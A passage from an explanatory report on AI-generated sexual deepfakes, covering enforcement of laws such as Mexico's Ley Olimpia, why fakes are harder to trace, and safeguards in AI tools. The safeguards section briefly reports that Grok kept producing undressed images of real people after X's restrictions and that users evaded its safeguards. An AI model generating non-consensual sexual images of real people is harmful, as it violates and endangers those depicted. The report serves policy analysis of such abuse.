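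The data also stop almost eight months before the 48-hour removal duty began, so the study tested only how people reacted to the prospect of the law and to its first few months. It covered public posting on websites that attract committed users, who may be the hardest to deter. A student who wants to make a fake of a classmate might react differently to the risk of a criminal record.

### Enforcement and police investigations

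A law can do little to deter people who don't expect the police to catch them. Mexico's 2021 federal reforms, the Ley Olimpia, set prison terms of three to six years for producing or distributing intimate content without consent. Yet Arora and colleagues report that about 95% of the 3,205 investigations into digital sexual violence that Mexico City authorities opened between 2020 and 2024 never reached the judicial stage. Only about 160 did. Some of the later investigations may still have been open, but delay can't explain so high a share across the whole period. The researchers attribute it to a lack of forensic capacity and training, lost evidence, and officials who blame victims.

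AI also makes perpetrators harder to identify, according to *Traces of Abuse*. If a woman's former partner posts a secret recording of her, the recording often identifies him, because few people could have made it and it may show his home or part of his body. A fake made from an ordinary photo on social media could have come from almost anyone. Blackmail also used to involve a longer exchange in which the perpetrator first obtained a picture, which gave investigators more contacts to trace, whereas a perpetrator with a fake can make the threat in the first message.

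The paper also describes an advantage for the police. Once they can search a suspect's devices, they may find records of how he made the image, as well as the image itself. But finding a suspect is a problem. Most victims in the three-country survey had never met the perpetrator in person, so police may often have no name to start with.

*Traces of Abuse* concludes from four invented scenarios that AI helps abusers overall. It explains convincingly why fakes are harder to trace, but it has no data on how much harder. Police forces could measure this by recording whether each case involved AI and comparing how often they identified a suspect in cases with and without AI. They would need to compare similar cases, such as threats from strangers, because AI-generated abuse more often involves people the victim has never met.

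### Safeguards in AI tools

The best evidence on safeguards is the sharp fall in Grok's images of people in minimal clothing on X in January 2026, as X brought in restrictions. The fall suggests that a company can quickly prevent much of the abuse on its own service, although some of it may have come from a fad ending. The restrictions sometimes failed. According to Engadget, NBC News found that Grok was still undressing real people in April, but that finding doesn't show how often this happened.

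Regulators were putting pressure on X at the time. Holder of the British law firm KANGS reports that Ofcom opened a formal investigation, and UNN reported an EU investigation in February. Public outcry added to the pressure, and the two influences are hard to separate. xAI has also begun suing users who it claims evaded Grok's safeguards.

App stores and advertisers are another place to intervene. Legal 500 reports that by April 2026 people had downloaded apps for making fake nudes 483 million times, and that these apps had earned more than $122 million. That is about 25 cents per download, so most people who install one probably pay little or nothing. These users might give up if they no longer came across the apps in stores and advertisements, but nobody has published a good test of this. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro summarise earlier research on other kinds of harmful content, where cutting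 off payments and advertising had only limited effects because websites and creators found other ways to earn money.

The main objection to all these measures is that some AI models are openly available, so no company controls how people use them. Farrago, an Australian student magazine, makes this point about a proposed ban, and Henry has also told ABC News (Australia) that people can misuse freely available software. The objection is sound for determined offenders but much weaker for people who act on impulse. Experimenting, showing off and joking were leading motives in the three-country survey, and the large number of sexualised Grok images suggests that many people will make them when it takes almost no effort.

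How many fakes safeguards could prevent depends on what share people make with mainstream tools, and what share of those users would stop instead of switching to something else. Neither figure is known. If mainstream tools account for 60% of fakes and half of those users would stop, effective safeguards would prevent 30% of all fakes, or 10% if mainstream tools account for only 20%. Future surveys could ask people who admit making images what kind of tool they used, whether a tool had ever refused and, if so, what they did next.
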